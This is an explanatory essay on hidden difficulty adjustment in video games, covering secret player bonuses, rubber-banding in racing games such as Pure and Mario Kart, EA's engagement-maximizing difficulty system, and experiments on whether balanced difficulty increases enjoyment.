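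*Hellblade: Senua's Sacrifice* tried to frighten players with a false warning that dying too often would erase their saved progress. Some people called this a hoax. Kotaku's writer found that the threat made fairly easy fights stressful.

### Help at another player's expense

A hidden bonus hurts nobody when the opponent is a program, but *Gears of War*, a shooter, reportedly gave one to people playing against other people. Lee Perry, a designer on the series, replied to Scheurle that newcomers to multiplayer started with major advantages, such as extra damage, which faded over their first few kills. Destructoid's *I love the way you lie* (2017) quotes the reply. WhatCulture's *10 Secret Ways Video Games Play YOU* records the reason Perry gave in a tweet he has since deleted: 90 percent of first-time players who didn't get a kill never played a second match.

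That figure doesn't show that the bonus kept anyone playing. People who get no kills may be less interested in shooters and might have left anyway. The bonus may not have been entirely secret. According to WhatCulture's *20 Things You Didn't Know About Gears Of War*, the designer Cliff Bleszinski told an interviewer about a similar bonus in *Gears of War 3*. It gave more health and damage to people with no achievements from the first two games.

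Still, whenever the bonus gave a newcomer a kill, another player died. An experienced player who lost this way would probably have blamed their own aim or timing, and might have changed a sound tactic. The studio could reply that experienced players will run out of opponents if newcomers leave. But golfers accept handicaps because everyone knows about them before the round starts, and these players didn't know about the bonus.

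### Stagecraft or false information?

The usual defence of hidden help is that players want the illusion. Meier spoke of an "unholy alliance" in which the designer keeps the player feeling like the star, and the player suspends disbelief. Scheurle compares hidden mechanics to magic tricks and argues that secretly stacking the odds is sometimes the best way to make a game feel good. She doesn't think the secrecy has to last, though. The replies to her question shocked some players, but she told her audience in 2018 that designers should be ready to explain their work even when it causes conflict.

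Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan offer a more general defence in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013), which defines benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. One of their examples is an early electronic telephone exchange that sometimes connected a call to the wrong number when it malfunctioned. Callers assumed that they had misdialled, so they hung up and tried again. They got their call, and the company kept its reputation for reliability.

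*BioShock*'s first shot fits this definition easily, since it gives the player a fair warning and the studio a happier customer. The *Gears of War* bonus fits only if the person on the losing side doesn't count as a user. Researchers have tested whether players would consent if a studio asked them, by telling people about aim assistance.

Critics object most to false numbers, because players use them to make decisions. In Red_Nova's forum thread *LYING TO PLAYERS*, a hobbyist designer sympathises with the aim in *Fire Emblem* of sparing players a death at 30 percent odds, but would rather display the adjusted number or a range. In another thread, *Question about character losses and added difficulty*, one player says that any bonus on the easier settings of *XCOM 2* should appear on the screen, and another calls the hidden help the biggest reason they don't play it. Scheurle's talk included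 a more extreme case from *Hi Octane*, a 1995 racing game. Its vehicles had different shapes and displayed different statistics, but according to its designer Alex Trowers they all handled identically, so comparing the statistics couldn't help a player choose between them.

False odds can also teach players to misjudge risk. A contributor to *Opinion On 1RN And 2RN?*, a discussion among *Fire Emblem* fans, complains that averaging two rolls "dupes players into thinking that low odds don't happen". This does little harm while the help lasts, but someone who has learned on Rookie that a 70 percent shot is safe will take the same shot on Legend, where three straight misses are more than fifty times as likely. *Dispatch* withdraws its help in the final episode, after a whole season has taught players that an 80 percent chance nearly always succeeds.

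The first-shot rule in *BioShock* is easier to defend on both counts. It contradicts no number that the game displays, and players who conclude that they have a moment to react after the first shot are right. *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game, has a similarly defensible streak breaker. Shacknews reports that its developers made the chance of a monster dropping a quest item rise with every unsuccessful kill until it reached 100 percent, so players who assumed that the item was bound to turn up soon were correct.

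Firaxis has also offered some help openly. *XCOM* normally saves its random numbers along with the player's progress, so reloading after a miss produces the same miss. *Enemy Within* added a menu option called Save Scum, which draws new numbers after each reload. Players could choose whether to use this option, while the streak breaker in the same game was hidden.

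## How does rubber-banding work, and why do players resent it?

Races are hard to keep close because small differences in speed add up. In a five-minute race at about 50 metres a second, a car that is 1 percent slower finishes about 150 metres behind. A player who is slightly better or worse than the computer's drivers will therefore spend much of the race alone, with nobody to overtake or hold off.

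Many racing games use rubber-banding to prevent this. According to Tomlinson and Melder's *An Architecture Overview for AI in Racing Games*, the usual aim is for the rivals to be beating the player at the start and losing by the finish, ideally with the player taking the lead in the last few hundred metres. Dash (2009), in *elastic happiness*, argues that this kind of balancing makes a game more satisfying for most players. The exception is the player in the lead, whom a badly designed game punishes for playing well.

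### Why early driving hardly counts

The simplest version of rubber-banding ties a rival's speed to its distance from the player. In an invented example, a rival normally drives at 50 metres a second. It gains 1 metre a second for every 20 metres it is behind the player, and loses 1 for every 20 metres it is ahead. The player drives at a steady 51 metres a second for five minutes.

Rubber-banding stops the player's lead from growing past 20 metres, because at that distance the rival also drives at 51. Without it, the player would win by 300 metres. A player who bought a better engine and drove at 52 would lead by 40 metres, so the engine adds only 20 metres to the lead instead of the 300 it would add in an ordinary race.

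If the player spins and loses 150 metres, the rival is now 130 metres ahead. It slows to 43.5 metres a second, and the player gets back in front after about 40 seconds. The player therefore still wins after a spin in the first 260 seconds, but loses after the same spin in the last 40. In an ordinary race, the player would still have won by 150 metres, whenever the spin happened.

Eduardo Jimenez worked on the AI of *Pure*, an off-road racing game that Disney's Black Rock studio released in 2008. In *The Pure Advantage*, Jimenez (2009) objects that rubber-banding lets the end of a race decide everything. Someone who drives well for the first 75 percent can lose through a single late mistake, while someone who drives badly at first can still win. Jimenez adds that players easily spot the unfairness, since most versions change the rivals' speed, making them absurdly fast or hopelessly slow.

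The program can easily slow a rival down by braking too early or taking corners too cautiously, but speeding it up is harder. A car can only corner as fast as its tyre grip allows, and a driver who exceeds that limit slides and loses time. Tomlinson and Melder therefore advise developers to balance the field against the player by changing the cars' tyre grip and engine power. A rival sped up this way has a better car than it appears to have, which players see as cheating when the cars are supposed to be equal.

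Tomlinson and Melder also describe a way to create chances to overtake that doesn't depend on the player. The game varies each driver's skill slowly over time, for example in a wave that repeats every 100 seconds. A driver who averages 99 percent of the possible pace is then easier to pass for short periods, though the player still has to be close enough to take advantage.

### How *Pure* arranged its rivals

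Black Rock first tried to do without any adjustment. Each computer-run rider in *Pure* had a set of skills, each rated from 0 (the worst performance the game allowed) to 1 (the best). One skill controlled how well the rider performed tricks and another how often the tricks failed. The difficulty level would set the range of ratings, so on normal difficulty the best rider might have 0.6 for every skill and the worst 0.4.

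This left the player racing alone for far too long. The developers could rarely match a player's ability exactly, so the game usually seemed too hard or too easy.

They kept these numbers as starting skills, but added an offset that could raise or lower them during the race. At first the offset depended on race position. Each rival tried to reach a particular place in the order, with first place reserved for the player. The rivals responded too slowly and finished in a random order, and the player was still alone much of the time. The team then divided the rivals into groups. Each group's leader aimed for a fixed place, and the rest tried to beat the leader of the next group. This was much more complicated and hardly worked better. Using position also ignores distance, since the rider in second place may be one metre or half a kilometre behind the rider in first.

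Each skill also had to respond smoothly to small changes, because Jimenez expected most adjustments to be smaller than 0.2. If a rider fails every trick at any skill below 0.5, for example, raising the skill from 0.3 to 0.4 changes nothing.

The solution that worked was a "race script", the designers' written plan for how a race should develop for players of different abilities. In the main script, the player starts among the riders at the back, works up through the field for the first 70 to 80 percent of the race, and then fights for first place.

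To carry out the script, the game gave every rival a target point, which was a certain distance ahead of or behind the player. It moved these points as the race went on. With 15 rivals in four groups, the targets were as follows:

| Group | Riders | At the start | 40% of the way | 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 4 | 500 m ahead | 250 m ahead | Level |
| Middle | 4 | 250 m ahead | Level | 250 m behind |
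| Back | 4 | Level | 250 m behind | 500 m behind |
| Close | 3 | Level | Level | Level |

The figures at 40 percent assume that the targets move at a steady rate. If the riders keep to their targets, the player passes the middle group at about 40 percent and reaches the leaders at about 80 percent. The close group stays near the player between those points.

Jimenez says the middle group falls back slowly enough for players to feel they deserved to pass it. In a 10-kilometre race, for instance, the group's target would drop back 500 metres while the player covered 8 kilometres, so the riders would have to be only about 6 percent slower than the player. That is much harder to notice than a car that suddenly brakes.

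The game then sets each rival's skill by a simple rule:

skill = starting skill + offset

The offset is proportional to the rival's distance from its target. It is positive if the rival is behind the target and negative if the rival is ahead. In Jimenez's illustration, the offset stops growing at 150 metres, and the difficulty level limits its size.

For example, a rider in the leading group might have a starting skill of 0.5 and a maximum offset of 0.2 in either direction. At 40 percent of the race, its target is 250 metres ahead of the player.

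| Rider's lead over the player | Distance from target | Offset | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 250 m past it | −0.2 (the limit) | 0.3 |
| 325 m | 75 m past it | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 250 m | On target | 0 | 0.5 |
| 175 m | 75 m short of it | +0.1 | 0.6 |

The rider 325 metres ahead of the player is 75 metres past its target. That is half of 150 metres, so the rider loses 0.1, half of the maximum 0.2. The rider 175 metres ahead gets better, whereas simple rubber-banding would slow it down because it is already ahead of the player.

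### Making late mistakes cheaper

Black Rock added special rules for both ends of the race. For the first 10 to 20 seconds, every rival had the highest skill level in everything, so that the rivals could pass the player and form their groups. Their skills then returned to normal over about five seconds. Some people still found the opening too easy, so the developers gave the rivals a bonus that shrank with each lap. In a three-lap race, it was 0.05 on the first lap, 0.025 on the second and zero on the last.

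The targets stopped moving for the final 20 percent of the race, which was meant to leave the player among the leaders. Over that stretch, the game gradually reduced the largest boost a rival could get to zero by the finish, but it could still make rivals worse by the full amount if the player fell behind.

In the same example, suppose the boost shrinks steadily, so that its limit is 0.1 at 90 percent of the race. A leading-group rider 75 metres behind the player then has a skill of 0.55 instead of the earlier 0.6, and by the finish it has only its starting 0.5. A rider 75 metres ahead of the player still drops to 0.4. If the player crashes near the end, the riders behind can't surge past with extra skill, and any who get ahead will slow down.

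This makes a late mistake less damaging, but it does little to make the early laps matter. The script still brings the leading group back to the player for the final stretch, however those laps went. They matter somewhat because the offset is limited, and a rival that would need more than the limit misses its target. So a player who rides very badly never catches the leaders, and one who rides very well gets away from everybody. Between those extremes, the rivals still cancel out much of the difference that good riding makes.

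### Did Black Rock really abandon rubber-banding?

Black Rock publicly rejected the technique. Iain Gilfeather, the lead gameplay programmer, told the 2009 Game Developers Conference Europe that it was "not fair" and "not fun", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Rubber banding is "not fair and not fun"*. He argued that players want opponents to follow the same rules they do, and that they feel "only along for the ride" when they see opponents adjusting to them. The studio's earlier *ATV* games had used rubber-banding, which gave the AI extra abilities, and some of the designers wanted to get away from it.

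Jimenez concedes that one could call the first version of the offset, which was based on race position, just a variant of rubber-banding. The team gave it another name because the phrase had a bad reputation. He introduces the whole article as describing "an alternative rubber band method".

The finished system also made rivals better or worse depending on where the player was, so Gilfeather's objection would apply to it as soon as players noticed. The studio's real aim seems to have been to hide the adjustment. Gilfeather said the designers wanted "no easily spotted race management", and Jimenez hopes that players never found the system obvious. He credits playtests with revealing the problems in earlier versions, but reports no figures on whether players noticed the final one.

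Still, simple rubber-banding only lets a designer choose how strongly the field bunches around the player, while a race script also lets them choose when each group should be near or far away. In a university lecture, Loiacono (2011) similarly calls the rubber band too simple and scripted strategies more customizable. Tomlinson and Melder describe a more direct kind of script, a "race choreographer", which can change a driver's skill halfway through a race or burst one of the car's tyres.

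Black Rock's later racing game *Split/Second* (2010) drew the same complaint. Its drivers can wreck the cars ahead by setting off explosions or bringing down buildings beside the track. Dave Mark, who writes about game AI, quotes a reviewer who found that rivals often closed six-second gaps within two seconds, and that falling from first place to fifth was common. The reviewer was probably exaggerating, since a rival would have to travel at four times the player's speed to close a gap that quickly, but even a much smaller surge would be easy to see.

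Mark thinks the design of *Split/Second* called for rubber-banding, because a player in first place has nobody ahead to blow up and so misses the game's main attraction. In *Mario Kart*, he argues, rubber-banding means that a leader who makes a mistake gets overtaken. In *Split/Second*, it is meant to keep the player from leading for long. The designers' idea of a fun race thus conflicted with the player's goal of getting in front and staying there.

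### Item boxes in *Mario Kart*

*Mario Kart*, Nintendo's series of cartoon racing games, also helps racers who are behind, but players can see much of that help. Racers drive through boxes to collect random items, such as mushrooms that give a burst of speed and shells to fire at others. Racers near the back are more likely to get the powerful items. The best known is the blue shell, which races to the front and hits the leader. As Mark notes, the game doesn't give one to a player in first place. Game Wisdom's *Explaining “Rubber-Banding AI” in Game Design* treats these item rules as a form of rubber-banding.

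The item rules differ from a hidden change of speed in ways that affect fairness. A player who loses the lead to a blue shell knows what happened, even if it was infuriating. The items also help both human and computer racers, so a player who suffers from them in one race may benefit in the next. Players don't see the exact odds, but they can learn the general pattern and plan around it.

Some players fall behind on purpose. The A.V. Club's *5 Games Totally Ruined By Rubberbanding AI* complains that the item rules encourage people to drive slowly, collect the best items and save them for the final stretch. As an invented example, suppose a player in fourth place could pick up an item that saves one second. By dropping to fifteenth, the player would lose five seconds but collect two items that each save four, for a net gain of three seconds instead of one.

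The trick works because the game gives help based on race position, which is a reasonable guide to who needs it as long as everyone is trying to go fast. Once players know that a low position brings rewards, a skilled driver can stay back on purpose and get the help meant for weaker drivers.

Simple rubber-banding also lets players take it easy early on, as in the example of the spin, but they gain only a rest. In *Mario Kart*, driving slowly for a while can produce a better result than driving well throughout.

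Nintendo has since made one of these rewards rarer, which made falling behind on purpose a little less worthwhile. *How to Update Mario Kart World*, Nintendo's update notes for the 2025 game in the series, lists a lower chance that players in low positions will get a Triple Dash Mushroom, which gives three bursts of speed. The change took effect in July 2025 and applies under every set of item rules except "Frantic". Nintendo gave no reason for it, and may simply have thought the item was too common.

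### *Need for Speed* and the Volkswagen that overtook a Lamborghini

When the street-racing game *Need for Speed* came out in November 2015, players and critics quickly criticized its catch-up system. We Got This Covered's *Need For Speed Rectifies Rubber-Banding, Introduces Community Events* described a Dodge Challenger overtaking a Lamborghini Huracán as soon as the Lamborghini's driver touched the brakes, and said only the last five checkpoints of a race mattered. Kato (2015), in *Need For Speed Update Addresses Game's Big Flaw*, found the system throughout the game, including in group events where drivers score points for sliding round corners.

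The cars made the adjustment hard to hide. A player who knows what a Lamborghini can do will be suspicious when a Volkswagen Golf shoots past it, to use one of The A.V. Club's examples. *Need for Speed* also sells players faster cars and performance upgrades, but a strong catch-up system cancels most of an upgrade's benefit, as the earlier engine example shows. Players could therefore feel that the game had wasted both their driving and their in-game money.

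Players objected to help in their own favour too. The A.V. Club describes races in which the leader stayed one corner ahead however well the player drove, then slowed inexplicably near the finish. The critic said that a win handed over like this didn't feel like a win. Sid Meier's testers happily took credit for lucky victories in *Civilization Revolution*, but they couldn't see the dice rolls. Players can see a car slow down on the final straight, which makes it much harder for them to credit the win to their own skill.

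Ghost Games, the studio that made *Need for Speed*, responded within weeks. In EA's *Under the Hood #1*, a post on the publisher's site, the studio acknowledged that rubber-banding had been much discussed and promised a "more balanced" version. A second post, EA's *Game Update*, said an update due on November 25 would change the AI's behaviour. The developers said they had read players' feedback and watched their videos and live streams, but they didn't explain what they had changed.

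The A.V. Club later wrote that the studio had removed the rubber-banding, but the two posts mention only balancing and adjusting it. Without knowing what the studio had changed, players couldn't easily tell whether rubber-banding had produced a close finish after the update.

Players also disagreed about a later game in the series, *Need for Speed Unbound*. A reviewer at Bleacher Report wrote that losing there felt better than losing to the "horrific" rubber-banding of other racing games. On EA's forum, a user named XGCSith complained that the AI needed serious work, and someone replied that it was the same rubber-banding as in *Super Mario Kart*. These are individual opinions, and people who enjoy close races have less reason to post. But they show that players can disagree about whether a game uses rubber-banding.

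### What changed in *Mario Kart World*?

*Mario Kart World* puts 24 racers on the track. In its Knockout Tour mode, the last four drop out at each of five checkpoints, leaving four to race for the win. Soon after the game came out in June 2025, players began complaining about the computer-controlled racers at 150cc, a fast speed class.

NintendoSoup's *Mario Kart World Appears To Have A Dynamic Difficulty System* collected claims from players who said they had tested the game and believed it was adjusting its difficulty to them. They said that when they led, the computer's racers could drive faster and often got powerful items, such as triple red shells, while in second place. In the forum thread *Mario Kart World*, Buizel described repeatedly leading for most of a Knockout Tour and then falling to fourth in the last two sections. Buizel also finished fourth when driving without boosts or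 drifts, which should have been slower.

This pattern fits an opponent that adjusts to the player, but it could have other explanations. A player who reaches the final section of a Knockout Tour and then has bad luck can't finish lower than fourth. Leaders are also natural targets. If we assume a leader has a 20 percent chance of a serious hit in each of six sections, the chance of getting through all six without one is about 26 percent. A computer racer in second place with triple red shells may have picked them up further back and kept them, as human players do.

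On July 29, 2025, Nintendo released version 1.2.0 of *Mario Kart World* with a patch note that reads, "Made COM weaker in everything other than 'Battle'", where COM means the computer's racers. Nintendo didn't say how or by how much it had weakened them, and it didn't mention any system that adjusts to the player. It could have cut their speed, given them worse items or weakened a catch-up rule. Video Games Chronicle's *Mario Kart World’s latest update makes CPU opponents easier* linked the change to complaints about 150cc races, where aggressive rivals made it hard to earn the top rating of three stars, which is a plausible motive but not one Nintendo gave.

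The update therefore doesn't settle whether the players were right. A better test would measure a computer racer's speed on the same stretch of track many times, with the player far ahead in some runs and far behind in others. A consistent difference in speed would be good evidence of rubber-banding, provided the racer used the same vehicle and no items in every run.

Studios can be more specific. In *New patch available now*, the notes for an update to the racing game *Screamer*, Milestone said it had made the AI less aggressive in Event 38 at all difficulty levels and had made rivals use an ability called Overdrive less often in Event 66. A player who had struggled with either race could see what had changed.

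Some players did not want Nintendo to weaken the computer's racers in *Mario Kart World*. Before the update, a player called yaoisprout wrote on a fan forum that earlier games in the series had been easy, and that finishing second to fourth on average at 150cc was a welcome challenge. Kotaku reported that some players who had earned three stars in every race before the update were claiming special bragging rights. The update weakened the opponents for everyone, which made three stars easier to earn, so the rating no longer showed how hard a player had worked.

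Nintendo's update notes up to version 1.8.0, released on September 9, 2026, list no further change to the strength of the computer's racers. Nintendo did adjust the item odds in March, June and September 2026, again without giving numbers. Other updates gave players more control and information. Since December 2025, players have been able to choose which items appear in some modes. Since March 2026, the game has shown up to two warnings at once when items such as red shells approach from behind. The June update let players see when a rival is holding a Super Horn, and the September update did the same for nine more items, including the Boomerang and the Fire Flower.

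## What happens when a game tunes its difficulty to the player?

Rubber-banding is one kind of dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA). Other kinds respond to deaths, missed shots or failed attempts at a level, and they can change almost anything in the game. Games have used DDA since at least 1981, according to Robb and Zhang's *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game* (2022).

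Most of these systems run as a loop:

1. The game measures how the player is doing.
2. It estimates how likely the player is to fail soon.
3. If that risk is too high or too low, it makes the game easier or harder.
4. It measures again, and the new results include the effect of its own change.

The rule for step 3 determines how often the player wins, even if the designer never chose a win rate. If a game becomes slightly harder after every win and slightly easier after every loss, it will settle around the difficulty at which the player wins half the time. If it becomes harder only after two wins in a row, it will settle where the player has an even chance of winning twice in a row, which means a win rate of about 71 percent. Under either rule, strong and weak players will end up near the same win rate, at different difficulties.

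A loop can also respond to luck as if it were skill. Someone who wins half their games will lose their next two a quarter of the time, so a game that eases off after two straight losses will often help a player who didn't need it. Waiting for more evidence avoids this but leaves a struggling player without help for longer.

### How Hamlet predicts trouble

In *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, Hunicke and Chapman borrowed a method that businesses use to avoid running out of stock. Their system, Hamlet, runs inside the engine of the shooter *Half-Life* and treats the player's health as the stock.

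Hamlet records the damage the player takes and calculates its average and spread. Say the damage averages *m* points a second, with a standard deviation of *s*. If each second is independent of the last, the total over the next *t* seconds roughly follows a normal distribution, with a mean of *m* × *t* and a standard deviation of *s* × √*t*. The player's health runs out if that total exceeds what is left:

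chance of running out = 1 − Φ((health − *m* × *t*) ÷ (*s* × √*t*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. As an invented example, take a player who loses 3 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and a health pack that restores 15 points:

| Health | Within 5 seconds | Within 10 seconds | Within 15 seconds |
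|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1% | 21% | 50% |
| 60, after a health pack | under 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

Hunicke and Chapman acknowledge that they assume the player has a constant chance of being hit, unaffected by earlier hits. Real fights are rarely like that, because an enemy with a clear shot at them usually keeps it for a few seconds. Hits then come in clusters, so a player who looks fairly safe on average is in more danger than the formula suggests.

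Hunicke and Chapman designed Hamlet to help players who were "flailing", which means repeatedly getting into situations that their supplies can't get them through. A high risk alone doesn't trigger help. In their example, a player with 45 percent health fights four enemies and keeps dying with most of them still standing. Hamlet might leave a health pack nearby, strengthen her ammunition, or make the enemies weaker or less accurate. If she still needed help, it could put more supplies on the bodies of defeated enemies, or replace the next enemies with a type she had beaten before.

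Changing an enemy that is already fighting has a quick and predictable effect, but the player may see it behave strangely. Changes to enemies that have yet to appear are harder to notice, but their effects are also harder to predict, and a bad guess may require a second correction during the fight. Hunicke and Chapman therefore planned to have Hamlet count a penalty against each intervention, based on factors such as how often the player had died at that spot and how often Hamlet had already intervened.

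They also described two overall policies. The "Comfort Zone" is meant to keep the player at about 50 percent health, with occasional dips towards 25 and rises towards 75. The "Discomfort Zone", for experienced players, has them fighting back from 15 or 20 percent most of the time. Both are bounded objectives, since a player already in the intended range needs no adjustment.

Hunicke and Chapman planned to attach heart-rate monitors to players and compare the game with and without Hamlet. They would consider Hamlet successful if players survived longer in the game and stayed equally aroused. Hunicke published a study using Hamlet in 2005. According to *Skilled Experience Catalogue* (2018), the study examined whether dynamic difficulty adjustment could work in a shooter without spoiling the core experience. *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health*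 (2020) lists the study's more generous supply of health packs among subtle adjustments that improved "the overall game experience or performance".

Extra health packs will nearly always keep a player alive longer, so they are almost guaranteed to improve performance. Better performance doesn't mean that players enjoyed the game more, or that they failed to notice the help.

### Hiding the adjustment, showing it or changing the pace

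Some hidden difficulty systems only make the game easier. The *Crash Bandicoot* games slow down obstacles and give extra hit points to players who keep dying. The lead designer, Jason Rubin, wanted to help weaker players without changing the game for better ones, according to doc.surf's *dynamic game difficulty balancing*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

In Capcom's horror game *Resident Evil 4* (2005), enemies reportedly become more aggressive and do more damage while the player is doing well, and ease off after the player gets hurt or dies. The game does not display these adjustments to the player.

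A year later, the same company's *God Hand*, a game about fist fights, showed the adjustment on screen. A meter rises through numbered levels to one called "Die" as the player fights well, and falls when enemies land hits. Enemies are more dangerous at higher levels, but defeating them there earns a larger bonus. Because the level is visible, players can tell when the game has become easier and don't have to wonder whether a win came from hidden help. They can also treat the level as a kind of score.

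*Left 4 Dead* (2008), Valve's cooperative zombie shooter, adapts to its players mostly by varying the pace. A program called the Director estimates each player's stress from events such as taking damage. When the stress peaks, the Director stops sending crowds of zombies for a while, then lets the pressure build again. The players choose the difficulty level, and zombies are as strong after a lull as before it. The Director's lulls depend on what has just happened to the players, unlike the retreats in *Pac-Man*, which are timed.

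Changes of pace are harder for players to notice. Players know how fast a car should go and how many bullets an enemy should survive, but they don't expect the next crowd at any particular time.

### Playing badly on purpose

A player who understands how a game adjusts its difficulty can manipulate the adjustment. The Wikipedia article on dynamic game difficulty balancing cites an example from the designers Andrew Rollings and Ernest Adams. One game set each level's difficulty according to how the player had done in the previous few. Players worked this out and deliberately played badly just before the hard levels. Dropping back in *Mario Kart* to collect better items is the same trick.

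Some arcade shooting games have a hidden difficulty level, called "rank", that rises as the player survives and grows stronger. In *Battle Garegga* (1996), firing and collecting upgrades also raise the rank, and losing a life lowers it. Experts reportedly lose lives on purpose at planned moments because they value an easier final stretch more than a spare life.

In *Homeworld* (1999), a space strategy game, the player's fleet carried over from one mission to the next, and the game matched the enemy's fleet to it. Players reportedly found a less painful method of dismantling ships just before a mission ended and rebuilding them in the next. In an invented example, a player who cut a fleet of 50 ships to 20 would face about 20 enemy ships and could soon have 50 again.

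Rollings and Adams concluded that designers should hide the adjustment. But this may only delay the problem, since players learned to control the rank in *Battle Garegga* even though the game never displayed it. Designers can also change what players gain by failing. *God Hand* gives larger rewards for fighting at a high level, so players who understand the system have a reason to raise the difficulty. In *Crash Bandicoot*, a player who dies repeatedly to earn an extra hit point loses lives in the process.

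### Difficulty that maximizes play

Electronic Arts (EA), a large games publisher, has used DDA to keep people playing for as long as possible. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked in a mobile puzzle game with more than two hundred levels. The player swaps neighbouring pieces to line up three or more of the same colour, and must win each level to unlock the next.

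Xue and colleagues represent a player's progress as a graph. Each point is one attempt at one level, such as the fourth attempt at level 30. A win leads to the first attempt at level 31, and a loss leads to the fifth attempt at level 30. After either result, the player may also quit for good. EA treated seven days without playing as quitting, and used past records to estimate how often people quit at each point.

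The expected number of rounds from any point on, including the current one, is then

*R* = 1 + *w*(1 − *a*)*N* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)*L*

where *w* is the chance of winning, *a* and *b* are the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss, *N* is the expected number of rounds from the start of the next level, and *L* is the expected number from the next attempt at this one. The program works backwards from the end of the game, where it sets *R* to zero. It also caps the number of attempts at a level at 30. At each earlier point, it chooses the win rate *w* that makes *R* largest.

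*R* is a straight line when plotted against *w*, so its highest point is always at one end of the available range. The calculation therefore picks either the easiest boards or the hardest, and a moderate win rate is never better than both.

On one level of EA's game, players won 75 percent of the time on the easiest starting board and 15 percent on the hardest. As an invented example with that range, suppose *N* is 20 rounds, *L* is 21, and 2 percent of players quit after a win:

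| Quit after a loss | Rounds expected on easiest board | Rounds expected on hardest board | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.7 | 20.9 | Hardest |
| 10% | 20.4 | 20.0 | Easiest |

When fewer than about 6.7 percent of players quit after a loss, the program gives players the board they are most likely to lose on, because a loss makes most of them play the level again. If more than that quit, the program lets them win.

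The last level is a starker case because a win there leads to no further rounds. The formula therefore selects the hardest boards on every attempt, no matter how many losing players will quit. Xue and colleagues give a related reason for counting rounds, which is that it prevents the program from rushing players to the end by making the game too easy.

EA changed the win rate by choosing among 100 starting boards for each level. Some began with many pieces of the same colour close together, which made matches easier to find. The system picked at random from the five most suitable boards so that players didn't keep getting the same one. Xue and colleagues rejected more obvious changes, such as lowering the target score, because players would notice on the next attempt and feel less proud of winning. They wanted the adjustment to be invisible so that players would not "feel coddled or abused".

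EA tested the system on some of its players, while a control group still got random boards. Over about six months, EA raised the share of players with DDA from 10 percent to 40 and then 70. Across the three phases and two kinds of phone, the DDA group played 4.4 to 7.9 percent more rounds and spent 4.4 to 9.0 percent more time playing. Revenue didn't differ significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mainly retained people who were close to quitting, and that such people seldom spend money.

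This is good evidence that the system increased play, since the comparison was experimental and went on for months. It is much weaker evidence that people had more fun. The reported measures were rounds, minutes and money, which don't distinguish players who are enjoying themselves from those who keep playing because they are annoyed at having lost the last round.

An easy board after several losses may seem like mercy to the player. EA's system offers one when the player is likely to quit, because it is designed to maximize the number of rounds played. Hamlet's Comfort Zone could provide similar help, but it would stop once the player's health was in range, while EA's objective has no upper limit. The public dispute over EA and dynamic difficulty adjustment has concerned its sports games, where a lawsuit alleged that the company secretly adjusted difficulty.

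### Is balanced difficulty more fun?

Designers often justify dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) with flow theory, which the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced in the 1970s. Flow is a state of complete, enjoyable absorption in an activity. According to the theory, people reach it when the challenge matches their skill. They get bored when the challenge is too low and anxious when it is too high. Hunicke and Chapman designed their DDA system, Hamlet, to keep players between boredom and anxiety.

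Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, tested this with an unusually precise opponent. They built a board game in which the player and the computer collect coins on a shrinking grid. The computer searches ahead by simulating thousands of games, as strong Go programs do. Such programs usually choose moves that lead to a win, but this one chooses moves that lead to a target final margin.

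The researchers assigned 311 paid online participants to three versions of the game. The opponent aimed to lose by 15 coins in the easy version, to draw in the balanced version, and to win by 15 in the hard version. Everyone played two full games, rated their enjoyment, and then chose whether to play again for no extra pay.

| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median margin for the player | +18 | −1 | −15 |
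| Players who won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Mean enjoyment score | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

The opponent came close to its targets, but the groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or in the share of players who played again. Cutting and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't search the results afterwards for a comparison that showed an effect.

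The balanced version produced close scores but uneven results. Its typical margin was near zero, but 63 percent of its players lost and only 13 percent won. Cutting and colleagues also found a small correlation between winning and playing again, which they thought broadly fitted earlier findings that people play easier games for longer. That is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which the group that always won was the least likely to continue.

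The study has other limits. Participants played for about seven minutes, and the novelty of the game may have hidden any effect of difficulty. The opponent also matched any improvement in the player's skill, so nobody got the satisfaction of gradually doing better against it. And the researchers didn't ask directly whether players had noticed the manipulation. They inferred that players hadn't, because all three groups reported similarly high feelings of control.

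*Objective Difficulty-Skill Balance Impacts Perceived Balance but Not Behaviour* (2023), a second preregistered experiment with 309 players and a similar game, found that players perceived the difference in difficulty but behaved no differently. This addresses the objection that players in the first study may not have felt the difference, which would matter because flow theory mostly concerns how hard a task feels.

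In November 2025, Biemer and Cooper found the same pattern in two other kinds of game, a dungeon game and a jumping game, with 160 players recruited for each (*Evaluating the impact of MDP-based level assembly on player experience*). One version of each game had a fixed order of levels. Three others assembled levels from short segments, unlocking new segments after wins and closing some off after repeated losses.

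The fixed order suited neither game. In the dungeon game, players given the fixed order won 76 percent of their levels, compared with 41 to 43 percent in the adaptive versions, and 26 of the 37 finished the game. In the jumping game, they won only about 13 percent, and most got stuck on the third or fourth level. The adaptive versions kept win rates between 29 and 50 percent across both games. Yet players' ratings of their experience hardly differed, and even the ratings for challenge showed no significant difference between people who won most of their levels and people who lost most of them.

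Biemer and Cooper suspect that paid participants were happy to play any game instead of duller online tasks. The same explanation would apply to the board game experiments. People who have bought a game, or who lose nothing by quitting, may be less patient, and EA's players, who were free to leave, did respond to difficulty.

Robb and Zhang compared dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) with constant difficulty and with difficulty that rose regardless of performance. Their 221 participants performed significantly better with DDA but did not report more enjoyment or flow. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. In one, casual players enjoyed a game more with DDA, while experienced players preferred difficulty that rose steadily, though only 19 of the 90 participants called themselves casual. In another, players found table tennis more engaging when projected images changed the size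 of each side of the table according to the score.

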